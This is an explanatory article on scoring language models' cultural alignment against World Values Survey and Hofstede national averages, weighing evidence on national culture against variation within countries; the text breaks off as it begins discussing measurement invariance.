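# National survey averages as targets for cultural alignment, and the risk of mistaking stereotypes for lasting value change

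## What it means to align a language model with a country

In research on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), cultural alignment is the degree to which a model's answers to questions about values agree with the answers of people in some society. Researchers usually measure it country by country. In a typical test, a researcher instructs a model to answer from the perspective of a Nigerian person and asks whether abortion is ever justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researcher repeats the question, asks others about God, authority and trust, averages the replies, and compares the averages with those of Nigerians who answered the same questions in a survey. The gap between the two is the model's score for Nigeria, and a smaller gap means better alignment.

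That score can be no more meaningful than the survey figure it is based on. Most of these figures come from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has asked people about their values and attitudes since 1981, and the Hofstede index, a set of country scores on dimensions such as individualism.

### The survey and the cultural map

Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, started the WVS, and national teams repeat it about every five years. Most studies of models use Wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered more than sixty countries and territories, including Nigeria. Each team drew a random sample of adults living in private households, whatever their citizenship or language. The target was an effective sample (the number of interviews, adjusted downward for the clustering of respondents) of 1,200 in countries with more than two million people, 1,000 in smaller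 ones, and 1,500 in very large and diverse ones such as Brazil and China. Interviewers mostly asked the questions face to face, though a few countries, including the United States and Canada, used the web or the telephone.

Each team also had to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. Nigerians speak several hundred languages, and only a handful can meet that threshold. The translations do not always have the same meaning. The English questionnaire has an item about casual sex, which in German is about intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and in Arabic is about sex outside a formal marriage. These back-translations come from *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which put 63 survey items to ten models in eleven languages. Some of the difference between two countries' averages may therefore come from differences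 in translation.

The full questionnaire has nearly 300 questions. Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel used ten indicators to place each country on a map with two axes. The axis from traditional to secular-rational values uses the importance of God, the justifiability of abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and the qualities children should learn at home. The axis from survival to self-expression values uses happiness, trust in other people, the justifiability of homosexuality, the signing of petitions, and a choice between national goals such as order or free speech. In a factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated answers, the two axes account for more than 70% of the variance between countries in the ten indicators. This figure excludes variation among people within each country. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports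 that countries have kept remarkably stable positions relative to one another since the 1980s, even as richer and better-educated generations move toward secular-rational and self-expression values.

Scoring a model on this map requires a calculation that works for both people and models. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) provide one in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, which covers 40 countries, including Nigeria. They count the question about children's qualities as four components (independence, determination, religious faith and obedience), for a total of thirteen. For each component, they take the average answer, subtract the mean of all survey respondents pooled across countries, and divide by the pooled standard deviation. They flip signs where necessary so that a higher number always means more secular or more self-expressive. A country's position on each axis is the simple average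 of its components on that axis, and the alignment score is the straight-line distance between the model's position and the country's.

Here is that calculation for the Nigerian test, using made-up numbers. Suppose the model answers the abortion question ten times, giving seven 1s, two 2s and a 4, for an average of 1.5. Suppose also that the pooled mean is 3.5 and the pooled standard deviation is 2.5.

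| Step (invented numbers) | Nigerian survey | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer on abortion, 1 to 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Same answer, standardized | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Traditional–secular axis, average of eight components | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| Survival–self-expression axis, average of five components | −0.30 | −0.14 |

The model is 0.12 too low on one axis and 0.16 too high on the other. The distance is √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.20.

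This model's error of 0.20 is half the average distance between a country and the center of the map (0.40) in the data of Daryani and colleagues. Given only a country's name, the four models they tested missed its latest surveyed position by an average of 0.153 (Gemini 3.6 Flash) to 0.238 (Qwen3.6-Plus). But errors on different questions can cancel out, so a model that is too traditional about God and too secular about authority could still match Nigeria's position exactly. Averaging also discards the spread of answers, so five 1s and five 2s would have given the same 1.5.

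### How Hofstede scores work

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch scholar of organizations, built his first country scores from questionnaires that IBM employees filled in around 1970, and published them in 1980. His index now has six dimensions: individualism, power distance (how far less powerful people expect and accept inequality), masculinity (a preference for achievement and material reward), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. New studies can use a questionnaire called the Values Survey Module, whose 2013 version has 24 questions, four for each dimension, with five possible answers to each question.

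A formula turns a group's average answers into a score. For power distance it is:

PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

Here each m is the group's average answer to one survey question. The questions ask how important it is to be consulted by one's boss (m07), how important it is to have a boss one can respect (m02), how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss (m20), and whether organizations should avoid giving anyone two bosses (m23). C is a constant that shifts the scores into a convenient range.

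Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, applied the six formulas to eight models. They put the questionnaire to each model fifty times per country, averaged the answers, and added up the absolute differences between the model's six scores and the country's published ones. A total of 90 means an average difference of 15 points per dimension. Every formula works on differences between answers, so a model that answered 3 to all 24 questions would score exactly the constant C on every dimension, and its nearest country would depend entirely on the constants the researchers had picked.

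Hofstede himself raised a more basic problem with the comparison. In a 2013 note on misuses of his questionnaire, he wrote that studies of new populations should not expect to reproduce his published scores. They usually reproduce the differences between countries, provided the samples match in everything except nationality. The conditions of use in Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* accordingly exclude single-country studies without a matched comparison. Comparing a model's scores for France with the published French scores looks very much like the excluded use. It would be closer to what Hofstede intended to compare the gap between the model's scores for France and Japan with the published gap.

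Evidence from human respondents supports the worry. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, gave three of the 2013 scales to 22,863 people in 57 countries and compared the resulting country scores with the published ones. The correlations were 0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence, all well below 0.40, the level under which they judge a measure inadequate. The questions within a scale also failed to vary together across countries. Students made up 79% of the sample, but poor matching does not seem to explain this failure, because the questions varied together little better when Gerlach and Eriksson kept only female students aged 18 to 28. A real sample of people from a country, scored as researchers score models, might well fail to match that country's published scores.

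Some of the published scores are also based on very little data. The Hofstede data combine the Arab countries, so *LLMs and Cultural Values* had to use a regional score for Egypt. For the four original dimensions, that score comes from 141 IBM employees in seven countries, whom the company surveyed between 1967 and 1973. Published scores can also change. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* attributes a marked drop in the United States' individualism score to a revision based on a 2017 study. A model's alignment score can therefore change even when neither the model nor the country has.

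### Three things a match can mean

If the measurement is sound and a model's answers are close to Nigeria's survey averages, what that closeness means depends on what the researcher asked the model for.

A model's answers may be forecasts of what people in a country would say. Daryani and colleagues asked their models for the percentage of a country's adults who would choose each answer, without assigning them a persona. When the question named no country, the models' answers lay 0.49 to 0.62 from the surveyed positions, and naming the country removed more than half of that error. This is decent evidence that the models can estimate where countries stand, but weaker evidence that they can estimate how countries change. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model reproduced only 45% to 68% of the movement. Even a correct forecast does not show what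 the model itself would favor.

Or the model may have imitated someone on request, as in the opening example. The usual tool is a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, and its exact wording matters more than it seems to. *LLMs and Cultural Values* tells the model to reply from the perspective of, say, "an American person". Tao and colleagues (2024), whose earlier work the same study summarizes, asked for an average human being who was born and lives in a given country. The first wording doesn't specify an average, so a model asked to answer as "a Nigerian person" could correctly give the views of any Nigerian, including one who disagrees with most others.

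Models imitate countries with uneven success. For seven of the eight models that Luther and Brown tested, naming a country reduced the total distance to the six countries in the study. But when they asked for French answers, every model's answers were closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5's French persona was 159 points from France and 75 from the United States. *LLMs and Cultural Values* also reports that a cultural instruction moves answers toward the named country, and works better than switching the language, but that the models remain biased toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

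The remaining possibility is that the model shows the country's values by default, without any mention of the country. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this by asking WVS questions twenty times with no information about the user and taking the most common answers. Most claims about the "American" values of language models concern this condition, and five of the eight models in Luther and Brown's study were closest to the United States by default. Llama 3.1, however, was closest to Iran, at 68 points. That result is not good evidence that the model has Iranian values. When Luther and Brown asked it to answer for particular countries, it moved away from the requested country in five cases out of six. Their formula is built on differences and constants, so some country has to be nearest, and a model may end up near it for no meaningful reason.

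A distance of 0.20 could mean that the model knows about Nigeria, can answer as a Nigerian when asked to, or answers that way by default, and the number alone doesn't show which. Only a match by default comes close to supporting the claim "this model has Nigerian values".

### Lasting values and stereotypes

All of these scores are based on declared values, which are the answers a model gives when someone asks it directly about values, as a survey does. They do not measure how the same model responds when a user wants advice on a marriage or help with a letter to a landlord.

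A stronger claim is that a model's values have changed durably, meaning that the change persists across wordings, languages, tasks, pressure or further training. A persona prompt is unlikely to produce such a change, because its effect may last only as long as the instruction stays in the conversation. Training is more likely to produce one, for example when developers train a model on Nigerian survey answers until the Nigerian profile appears by default.

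Researchers can test for durability by rewording or translating the questions, or reordering the answer options, and checking whether the answers hold. Instead of asking the model to pick a number, they can ask it to settle a dispute or give advice that depends on the value being tested. They can also argue against the model's answer over several turns, or insist that the answer is wrong. Finally, they can train the model further on unrelated material and then repeat the original questions.

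A model that passed all of these tests might have acquired values, or it might have acquired a stereotype. Social psychology has a fairly exact account of stereotyping. In *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes*, Fiske and Neuberg (1990) place judgments of a person on a continuum according to how much they draw on that person's particular attributes. At one end, the judge assumes that a man cares about money because he is a banker, and at the other, the judge relies on what this banker has said and done. *The dynamic interactive model of person construal* summarizes the theory as a sequence in which the judge first categorizes the person, which activates the stereotype, and attention or motivation may then lead the judge to consider the individual evidence.

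Earlier experiments had shown what kind of information moves people along the continuum. In *Category-based and attribute-based reactions to others*, Fiske, Neuberg and colleagues (1987) had subjects rate the likability of occupations and traits separately, and later evaluate people described by an occupation and some traits. The more easily a person fit the category, the more the evaluation tended to follow the occupation, while subjects made more use of the traits when these fit badly. In a second study, subjects who thought aloud checked the fit between label and traits unprompted.

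On this account, stereotyping means treating a person as if they hold the values thought typical of their group, regardless of the evidence about that person. Zhong and colleagues use the word in the same sense when describing language models, and add that it does not imply intentional bias.

Under this definition, the Nigerian test cannot show whether a model is stereotyping. The prompt gives only a nationality, so the model has no individual evidence to ignore, and the national average may be the best available guess. The model would be stereotyping if the prompt described a 24-year-old student in Lagos who has left her church and it still gave the national answer. The test includes no such details, so a model that would adjust its answer for her and a model that would not can receive the same score.

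Suppose developers train a model until its default answers lie very close to Nigeria's point on the map, and the answers stay there despite rewording, translation, new tasks, argument and another round of training. That point is an average over adults who disagree with one another, and it will probably have moved by the next survey wave. If the target is one fixed profile per country, what can we conclude from a lasting match?

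## The case for national averages as a target

A lasting match with Nigeria's survey averages is valuable only if those averages describe something real about Nigeria. Several prominent cross-cultural researchers argue that they do. They hold that countries differ in measurable ways that last for decades, and that a country's average reflects such a difference without implying that any particular citizen shares it. People who test language models also need these averages, because they can't show that a model leans toward Western values without comparing it with figures for Western and other countries.

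### Nations as cultural units

Hofstede defined culture as "the collective programming of the mind" that distinguishes the members of one group from those of another. For national culture, the group is the nation, as BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* explains. Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue in *On “Nationology”* that if culture is collective by definition, it is a mistake to object to national culture by pointing out how much individuals differ.

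Akaliyski and colleagues picture a national culture as a gravitational field that pulls people into orbit around the nation's central tendency. People also feel other pulls, but subcultures stay within its orbit. In World Values Survey data, the researchers found that individuals' values cluster in concentric circles around their nation's center, and that groups within five large countries cluster by nation. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, along with social and demographic categories, explained almost no variation beyond what nations already explained.

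Much of this depends on averaging. Nations capture most of the variation in values, they report, once individuals have been averaged into towns or regions. To see why that step matters so much, treat a person's answer as the country's average, plus the town's departure from that average, plus the person's own departure from the town's. If the three parts are independent, their variances add up, and the share of variation among individuals that lies between countries is:

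V(country) / [V(country) + V(town) + V(person)]

Averaging the responses of n people in each town divides the last term by n. Suppose the three variances are 10, 2 and 88. Countries then account for 10% of the variation among individuals. With 100 respondents per town, countries account for 10 / (10 + 2 + 0.88), or 78%, of the variation among town averages, even though nobody's values have changed.

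Akaliyski and colleagues say that averaging removes random noise and arbitrary variation. Some of what it removes surely is noise, since respondents misread scales and answer carelessly. But averaging also removes real disagreement, such as that between a Nigerian who thinks abortion is sometimes justifiable and a neighbor who thinks it never is, both of whom contribute to the 88. Whether that is a gain depends on whether the aim is to describe the country as a whole or the range of views within it.

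### Do regions and peoples cluster by country?

Defining culture as collective doesn't show that the nation is the right collective. Minkov and Hofstede (2012) tested whether it is in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, and van Pinxteren (2019) describes their test and repeats it in a different form in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*. Minkov and Hofstede ran a cluster analysis on WVS data from 299 regions in 28 countries, which groups regions that lie above and below the average on the same questions. If national culture matters, regions should cluster with others from their own country.

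Sub-Saharan Africa was a hard case because colonial powers had drawn its borders with little regard for language or culture. Even so, 58 of the 64 African regions clustered with the rest of their country; the exceptions were three regions of Burkina Faso and three of Zambia. This result is impressive, though the method was somewhat flexible. Minkov and Hofstede chose their 26 questions by trial and error, and when a cluster contained regions from several nations, they looked for national subclusters within it.

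Van Pinxteren's main doubt is that regional averages can hide differences between ethnic groups. If two ethnic groups are spread evenly over two regions, both regions will have the national average, however much the groups disagree. He therefore sorted people by ethnic group or home language, using the 2014–15 round of Afrobarometer, a survey of African public opinion. Of 187 groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries, 126 (67%) clustered with others from their country. In Nigeria, the Hausa, Yoruba, Edo and Idoma were in one cluster, while the Igbo and the Ibibio were each in a different one. Zambia's four groups were in four different clusters.

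Afrobarometer's questions are mostly about democracy and governance, so the drop from 91% to 67% may come partly from the questions as well as from the groups. Still, the two results together are decent evidence that nationality affects values even where borders are recent and arbitrary, but weak evidence that it does so equally everywhere. Nations are also not the only plausible cultural units. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* examined 18,768 respondents in 60 Russian regions and found an individualism dimension among the regions much like the one found among nations.

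### A fact about a population

Defenders of national averages accept that people within a country differ. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* warns that there can be quite a bit of variation within a country, and that its world maps of country scores should be read as rough "climate maps". In *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024) distinguish two research traditions with different goals. One asks how culture shapes the psychology of individuals, while the other, which Hofstede pioneered, compares societies.

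This separation lets defenders answer the charge of stereotyping. If Nigerians' average answer on abortion is 2.0, that number describes them as a group, and it is still accurate even if millions of them answer 8.

This answer works well for a sociologist, who can leave the average in a table of countries. It works less well for a chatbot, which talks to one person at a time. If developers train a model to give the Nigerian average, a student in Lagos who has left her church will get the same response as everyone else unless the model also learns when to depart from that average.

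Anyone who accepts national averages as a target must still choose which ones to use. Many model studies treat Hofstede's index as the correct answer, but Minkov (2017), one of the strongest defenders of national culture, wrote in *A revision of Hofstede’s model of national culture* that the model "rests partly on faith" and that nobody had ever fully replicated it.

### Measuring a Western lean

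The practical argument for a target is that testing whether models lean toward Western values requires reference points from which to measure their distance. The most detailed recent evidence covers Europe. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the 2023–24 European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. They avoided the WVS partly because models have very likely memorized its questions and published results.

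The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. Wightman and colleagues put each survey question to each model twenty times, in English and without naming a country, and kept the most common answer. Their main analysis uses the 45 items that every model answered. The alignment score compares a model with one person at a time:

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

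Someone who answers 2 on a five-point scale scores 0.6 with a model that answers 4. A person's score is the average over the questions, and the score of a country or social group is the average over its people.

Swedes had the highest scores and Bulgarians the lowest, with a gap of 0.09 averaged across the models. Scandinavian and central European countries scored well, while some Balkan and Baltic ones scored badly. The widest gap for any social variable was smaller, at 0.051, and separated Protestants from Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Scores also rose with education and financial comfort, so the familiar lean toward rich Western countries is accompanied by a lean toward the more educated and financially comfortable people within them.

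Differences in social make-up, such as the share of graduates or believers, account for little of the gap between countries. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same make-up as the whole sample, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.0231 to 0.0228 for DeepSeek V4. The largest drop, for Mistral Large, was only about 15%.

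They then used statistical models to predict individual scores, and tested the predictions on respondents whose data had not been used to fit the models. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight language models. For every language model, country explained about as much as all 15 social variables together, or more. Those variables included education, income, occupation, religion, generation and time spent online. Country and social variables combined explained more than either did alone, from 27.8% for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Allowing the variables to interact improved the predictions only moderately, which suggests that social divisions affect the scores in much the same way across Europe.

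A person's country predicts how close her answers are to a model's as well as fifteen other facts about her do, and a defender of national averages could fairly cite this. But predicting how close she is to a model is different from predicting her values. Suppose a model answers 3 on a five-point scale. People who answer 1 and 5 hold opposite views, but both score 0.6. If everyone in one country answered 1 and everyone in another answered 5, country would explain none of the variation in scores, even though the two countries could hardly differ more. The results also support this distinction. All ten models were compared with the same respondents on the same questions, but country explained almost four times as large a share of the variation for one model as for another.

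The results also depend on which questions count as questions about values. Twenty-one of the items come from a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Each describes a person, such as someone who wants to be rich or thinks people should follow rules, and respondents say how much that person is like them. When Wightman and colleagues analyzed these items alone, country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium 3.5, both in absolute terms and relative to the social variables. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country still explained far more than the social variables did.

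This fits better with Fischer and Schwartz (2011), who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader set of questions may largely reflect a country's political climate and media. If so, a national average is a better target for public opinion than for basic values. The cultural map covers both, with some questions about God and obedience and others about abortion and petitions.

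Wightman and colleagues found a lean toward richer and more Western countries without using a country-average target, which further complicates the practical argument. They compared each model with individuals and averaged afterward. Showing the lean requires survey data from many countries, but researchers don't have to reduce each country to a single value before the comparison.

### How far naming a country moves the answers

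If models default to Western values, the easiest remedy is to name another country in the prompt. Tao and colleagues tried this in 2024, when they placed GPT models' answers on the cultural map. Later studies mostly agree that such instructions help, but how much depends heavily on their wording.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested the phrasing by putting four versions of 101 WVS questions to four models. They did this for 13 pairs of a language and a country, such as Arabic in Jordan, English in Kenya and French in Canada. One version was just the question in the local language. For Kenya, the other three added "I am from Kenya", told the model to answer as if it were from Kenya, or asked how someone from Kenya would answer.

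For each answer, they measured the gap between the model and the people surveyed in that language and country. On questions with ordered options, this is the average distance between the model's answer and the respondents' answers, as a share of the scale. On other questions, it is the share of respondents who chose a different answer. The alignment score is how much the prompt reduces this gap compared with the model's answer to the plain question in English, so a negative score means the prompt made the match worse.

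| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Answer as if from the country | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

For three of the four models, asking for a prediction worked best, and translation alone did little or made results worse. Gemini led, but it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

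Even the best results are modest. GPT-5.4's gap fell from 0.343 to 0.270, or about 21%, and Claude's fell by only 6%. GPT-5.4's predictions differed from its plain English answers by 0.261 on average, far more than the 0.073 by which its gap shrank, so much of the change brought it no closer to the people surveyed.

Daryani and colleagues found a much larger effect: naming a country removed more than half of the models' error on the cultural map. Differences between the two measures probably explain a good part of this. Errors on separate questions can cancel out when answers are combined into a position on the map, while Wedgwood and colleagues count the gap on every question. Wedgwood and colleagues also compare a single answer with a whole population, so the gap can't reach zero where people disagree. If half of a country chose one end of a scale and half chose the other, every possible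 answer would be off by 0.5.

The gains were largest for countries whose values differ most visibly from those of the English-speaking West. Jordan gained most with three of the models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. Great Britain, Canada and the United States gained least, partly because there was less to correct, and Qwen's predictions for all three were worse than its plain English answers. Wedgwood and colleagues also conclude that models handle large, obvious contrasts between countries better than small differences among similar ones.

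The same division appears among topics. All four models improved most clearly on religion, and trust in institutions was much harder. GPT-5.4 overestimated Indians' trust and missed the unusually high trust Chinese respondents report. Models built for a particular language did not do better in countries where it is spoken. Jais, an Arabic model, lost 0.022 on average when asked to predict answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while the four general models gained between 0.036 and 0.121.

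Wedgwood and colleagues call a large gain "strong" in a purely descriptive sense and take no position on whether a model ought to match a country's answers under any of the prompts. Someone who asks how Egyptians would answer a question about divorce presumably wants the Egyptian figures. But if a user mentions that she is from Egypt and asks for advice about her own divorce, she may not want them, and a survey of Egyptians cannot settle what the model should tell her.

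## The case against treating a country as its average

Social scientists criticized national averages long before anyone compared them with a language model's answers. Their main objection is that people's values vary much more within countries than between them. An accurate average for Egypt may therefore be a poor guide to the views of an Egyptian woman who wants advice about her divorce.

### Splitting the variance

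To find out how small that part is, researchers split the variance, which is the average squared distance between people's answers and the overall average. If every person belongs to exactly one country, the total divides in two:

total variance = variance between countries + variance within countries

The between-country part measures how far country averages lie from the overall average, and the within-country part measures how far people lie from their own country's average. Dividing the between-country part by the total gives the country's share, which statisticians estimate with the intraclass correlation.

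Suppose two countries of equal size answer a ten-point question with averages of 4 and 6, and the standard deviation within each is 2.5. The overall average is 5, and each country's average is 1 point away from it, so the variance between countries is 1² = 1. The variance within countries is 2.5² = 6.25. Differences between countries therefore account for 1 / 7.25, or about 14%, of the total variance.

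A two-point gap between two countries' averages would stand out in any table of countries. If answers within each country had a standard deviation of 2.5, and each sample had 1,200 respondents, a common target for the World Values Survey, the gap's standard error would be about 0.10, far too small for chance to explain the gap. But if answers were roughly normally distributed and we drew one person at random from each country, the difference between the two people would have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.5 × √2, or 3.54. The person from the country with the higher average would score higher about 71% of the time. About 34% of the people in each country would be closer to the other country's average than to their own.

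Even a smaller gap of 0.3 points would be almost three standard errors wide, but a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring country would outscore one from the other country only 53% of the time. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, call comparing averages without regard to the variation around them a classic error. They argue that a country can stand in for a culture only if its residents have similar values and residents of other countries have different ones. The two countries in the example have clearly different averages, but the residents of each vary widely.

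### How large the country's share is

Hofstede himself reported that country explained very little of the variation in answers to his survey. Taras and colleagues cite his figure of 4.2%, along with a later re-analysis by Gerhart and Fang, who put the share between 1% and 7% for the questions behind his dimensions.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used much broader data in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, combining three sources: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries who completed Schwartz's value survey, 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries who completed his later portrait questionnaire, and 84,887 people from representative WVS samples in 62 countries. Each source measures values differently, so a quirk of one questionnaire is unlikely to explain a pattern that appears in all three.

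"Whence Differences in Value Priorities?" (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) found more consensus than disagreement about values across countries, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values seemed to be good candidates for culture in the sense of values that people in one country share with each other but not with foreigners.

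Fischer and Schwartz tested and ruled out two explanations of their results that a defender of national culture could offer. Both are ways that surveys could hide real differences between countries. The first is that respondents may compare themselves with people in their own country. If a respondent in Japan judges her obedience against that of other Japanese people, and a Dane judges his against that of other Danes, both may end up in the middle of the scale. The second is that respondents in some countries may prefer certain parts of a scale.

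However, the country's share can be low even when people within each country largely agree. Suppose two countries average 8.9 and 9.1 on the importance of kindness, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. The country's share is under 4%, yet about two-thirds of people are within half a point of their country's average. That average describes them well, but it describes people in the other country almost as well.

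People in different countries also rank whole sets of values similarly. Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared average rankings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, schoolteachers in 56 and college students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or more with the order common to all of them. A model that had learned this common order but nothing about Nigeria could therefore produce a ranking that correlates highly with Nigeria's, or with almost any other country's.

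The country's share also varies widely by topic. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated it for 243 variables in the seventh wave of the WVS, using 87,882 people in 59 countries. They grouped the variables by topic in two ways, first by the survey's own headings and then by the judgments of twenty graduates from English-speaking countries. In the graduates' grouping, the average share was 31% for sexuality, 26% for religion, 17% for migration and for corruption, 13% for the economy, and 9% for science and technology. The share did not exceed 50% for any variable. The pattern across topics stayed much the same when they replaced countries with towns, regions or broad cultural zones.

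Several of the cultural map's questions concern religion and sexuality, the topics on which countries differ most, so the map makes countries look further apart than most of the questionnaire would. The map also includes questions about children's qualities, for which the average share was below 10%.

The table below converts some of these shares into comparisons between people, assuming two countries of equal size whose answers are normally distributed with the same spread.

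| Country's share of the variance | Where the figure comes from | How often a person from the higher country scores higher | People closer to the other country's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | Hofstede's survey | 62% | 42% |
| 9% | WVS, science and technology | 67% | 38% |
| 14% | The invented example above | 71% | 34% |
| 26% | WVS, religion | 80% | 28% |
| 31% | WVS, sexuality | 83% | 25% |

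Real surveys cover dozens of countries, and some pairs are much further apart than the two in this case. Knowing that one person is Swedish and another Nigerian could be a good basis for guessing which is more religious. But even for sexuality, the topic with the largest share, a quarter of people in the two-country case are closer to the other country's average than to their own country's.

### Students, managers and other samples

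The best-known figure in this debate is that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. It comes from Taras and colleagues, and is usually treated with too little care. They gathered 558 publications that had measured values with Hofstede's framework, 419 of them journal articles and most of the rest doctoral dissertations. They converted the results from eight kinds of questionnaire to a common scale, weighted them by sample size, and split the variance for each of Hofstede's four original dimensions into differences between and within countries. Differences between countries accounted for 16% to 21% of the variance, and differences within countries for the other 79% to 84%.

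This analysis treated each sample as one unit. A survey of 200 Turkish students, for example, contributed a single average for power distance, which left out the differences among the students. Such averaging should raise the country's share of the variation, as it did when Akaliyski and colleagues averaged people into towns and regions, yet countries still accounted for only about a fifth.

Other features of the data lower the share. The samples included workers, students and top managers, surveyed in different decades, and such groups would differ even in a country with a single culture. Taras and colleagues had too few studies from some places, so they merged the Arab countries into one unit and most of Africa into another. Any difference between Egypt and Morocco, or between Nigeria and Kenya, therefore counted as variation within a "country". Their figure is good evidence that a national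 average poorly describes particular groups such as students or managers. It is much weaker evidence of how much individuals differ, which the analyses of individual answers measure better.

Taras and colleagues then looked for groupings that worked better than countries. Sorting the samples into seven occupations accounted for about half of the variation in power distance. Occupation accounted for less of the variation in masculinity than country did (12.8% against 18.5%), but with far fewer categories. Age and gender explained very little. When the researchers used a statistical procedure to find the clusters, eight or fewer were always enough, and four were enough for individualism, divided mainly by personal and national wealth. They conclude that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

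Several of their other successful groupings are weaker evidence against grouping people by nation than they seem. Economic freedom, corruption and long-term unemployment are characteristics of countries at a given time, so sorting samples by them still sorts people by where and when they live. These results suggest that national conditions matter, and that countries with similar conditions may have similar values. A separate profile for each country could then be unnecessary, but that would not mean nationality is irrelevant.

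The history of some borders is another reason to doubt national averages. Taras and colleagues point out that the British created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighboring colonies for administrative convenience, and argue that tribal histories often outweigh national institutions there. Van Pinxteren's analysis of ethnic groups supports this only in part, since four of the Nigerian groups clustered together. Using averages for smaller regions would not solve the problem either. Researchers have published separate averages for the language regions of Switzerland and for English- and French-speaking Canada, but often without reporting how much people within each region differ, so they still treat each region as its average.

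### From the group to the person

The ecological fallacy is inferring what individuals are like from figures about their group. One form is assuming that a person matches her country's average. A less obvious form is assuming that traits that go together across groups also go together in individuals. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration of this second form in 1950, using the United States census. States with more foreign-born residents tended to have less illiteracy, but foreign-born people were more likely than native-born people to be illiterate. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the rest of the population was more literate.

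The same reversal can occur with values. Imagine three countries that average 3, 5 and 7 on both the importance of free time and the importance of challenging work. Across countries, the two averages are perfectly correlated. But suppose that within each country, anyone who scores a point above the national average on one question scores a point below it on the other. A researcher could combine the two questions into a dimension that ranks the countries reliably, but it would not correspond to any trait that distinguishes citizens of the same country from each other.

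Hofstede's dimensions do have this gap between levels, though perhaps without a reversal. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues note in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* that Hofstede identified four dimensions among countries but found no matching dimensions among individuals. His description of the Netherlands as individualist compares its average answers with those of other countries, so calling a particular Dutch accountant individualist requires a different measure and separate evidence.

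Researchers in management and psychology often ignored this. One study that Taras and colleagues quote sorted participants into high and low power distance by their country of origin, without measuring their own values. Paul Brewer and Sunil Venaik objected to this use of national scores to characterize individuals. In a 2002 critique, Brendan McSweeney attacked an earlier step in Hofstede's argument, which inferred a culture shared by a whole nation from questionnaires filled in by IBM employees. In an NC State press release, Kirkman warned that if a US manager moves to a foreign office and makes decisions based on national stereotypes, those decisions could go badly wrong.

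Hofstede replied that his model applies only to nations, and again insisted on matched samples. He defended using nations on practical grounds, writing that they "are usually the only kind of units available for comparison." His reply answers well the charge that he confused countries with individuals, because he had never offered the scores as descriptions of individuals, but it doesn't address McSweeney's doubt about the national scores themselves. Taras and colleagues complain that the reply had an unfortunate effect on the field, because authors kept using country scores and added a paragraph on their limitations.

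If Hofstede is right about how his scores should be used, testing a language model on them is harder to justify, because a model is not a nation. Luther and Brown treated fifty replies from one system as a sample of fifty people. The replies could also be seen as one respondent answering fifty times, and Hofstede's formulas have no established meaning for a single respondent. A close match with the Dutch scores would show that the model can produce the Dutch numbers, but it is unclear whether it would show anything that should be called individualism.

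Many researchers turned to measuring people directly, which avoids the ecological fallacy. But Taras and colleagues argue that values form a culture only if some population shares them, and measuring individuals does not show which population that is. The values found in a survey of a hundred students in Lagos, for example, might be shared by Nigerians, students, Lagosians or young city-dwellers worldwide.

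### Whether a question measures the same thing everywhere

So far the argument has assumed that a 6 in one country and a 6 in another express the same view. Survey researchers call this measurement invariance, and they test for it by treating an answer as the product of an underlying value that they can't observe:

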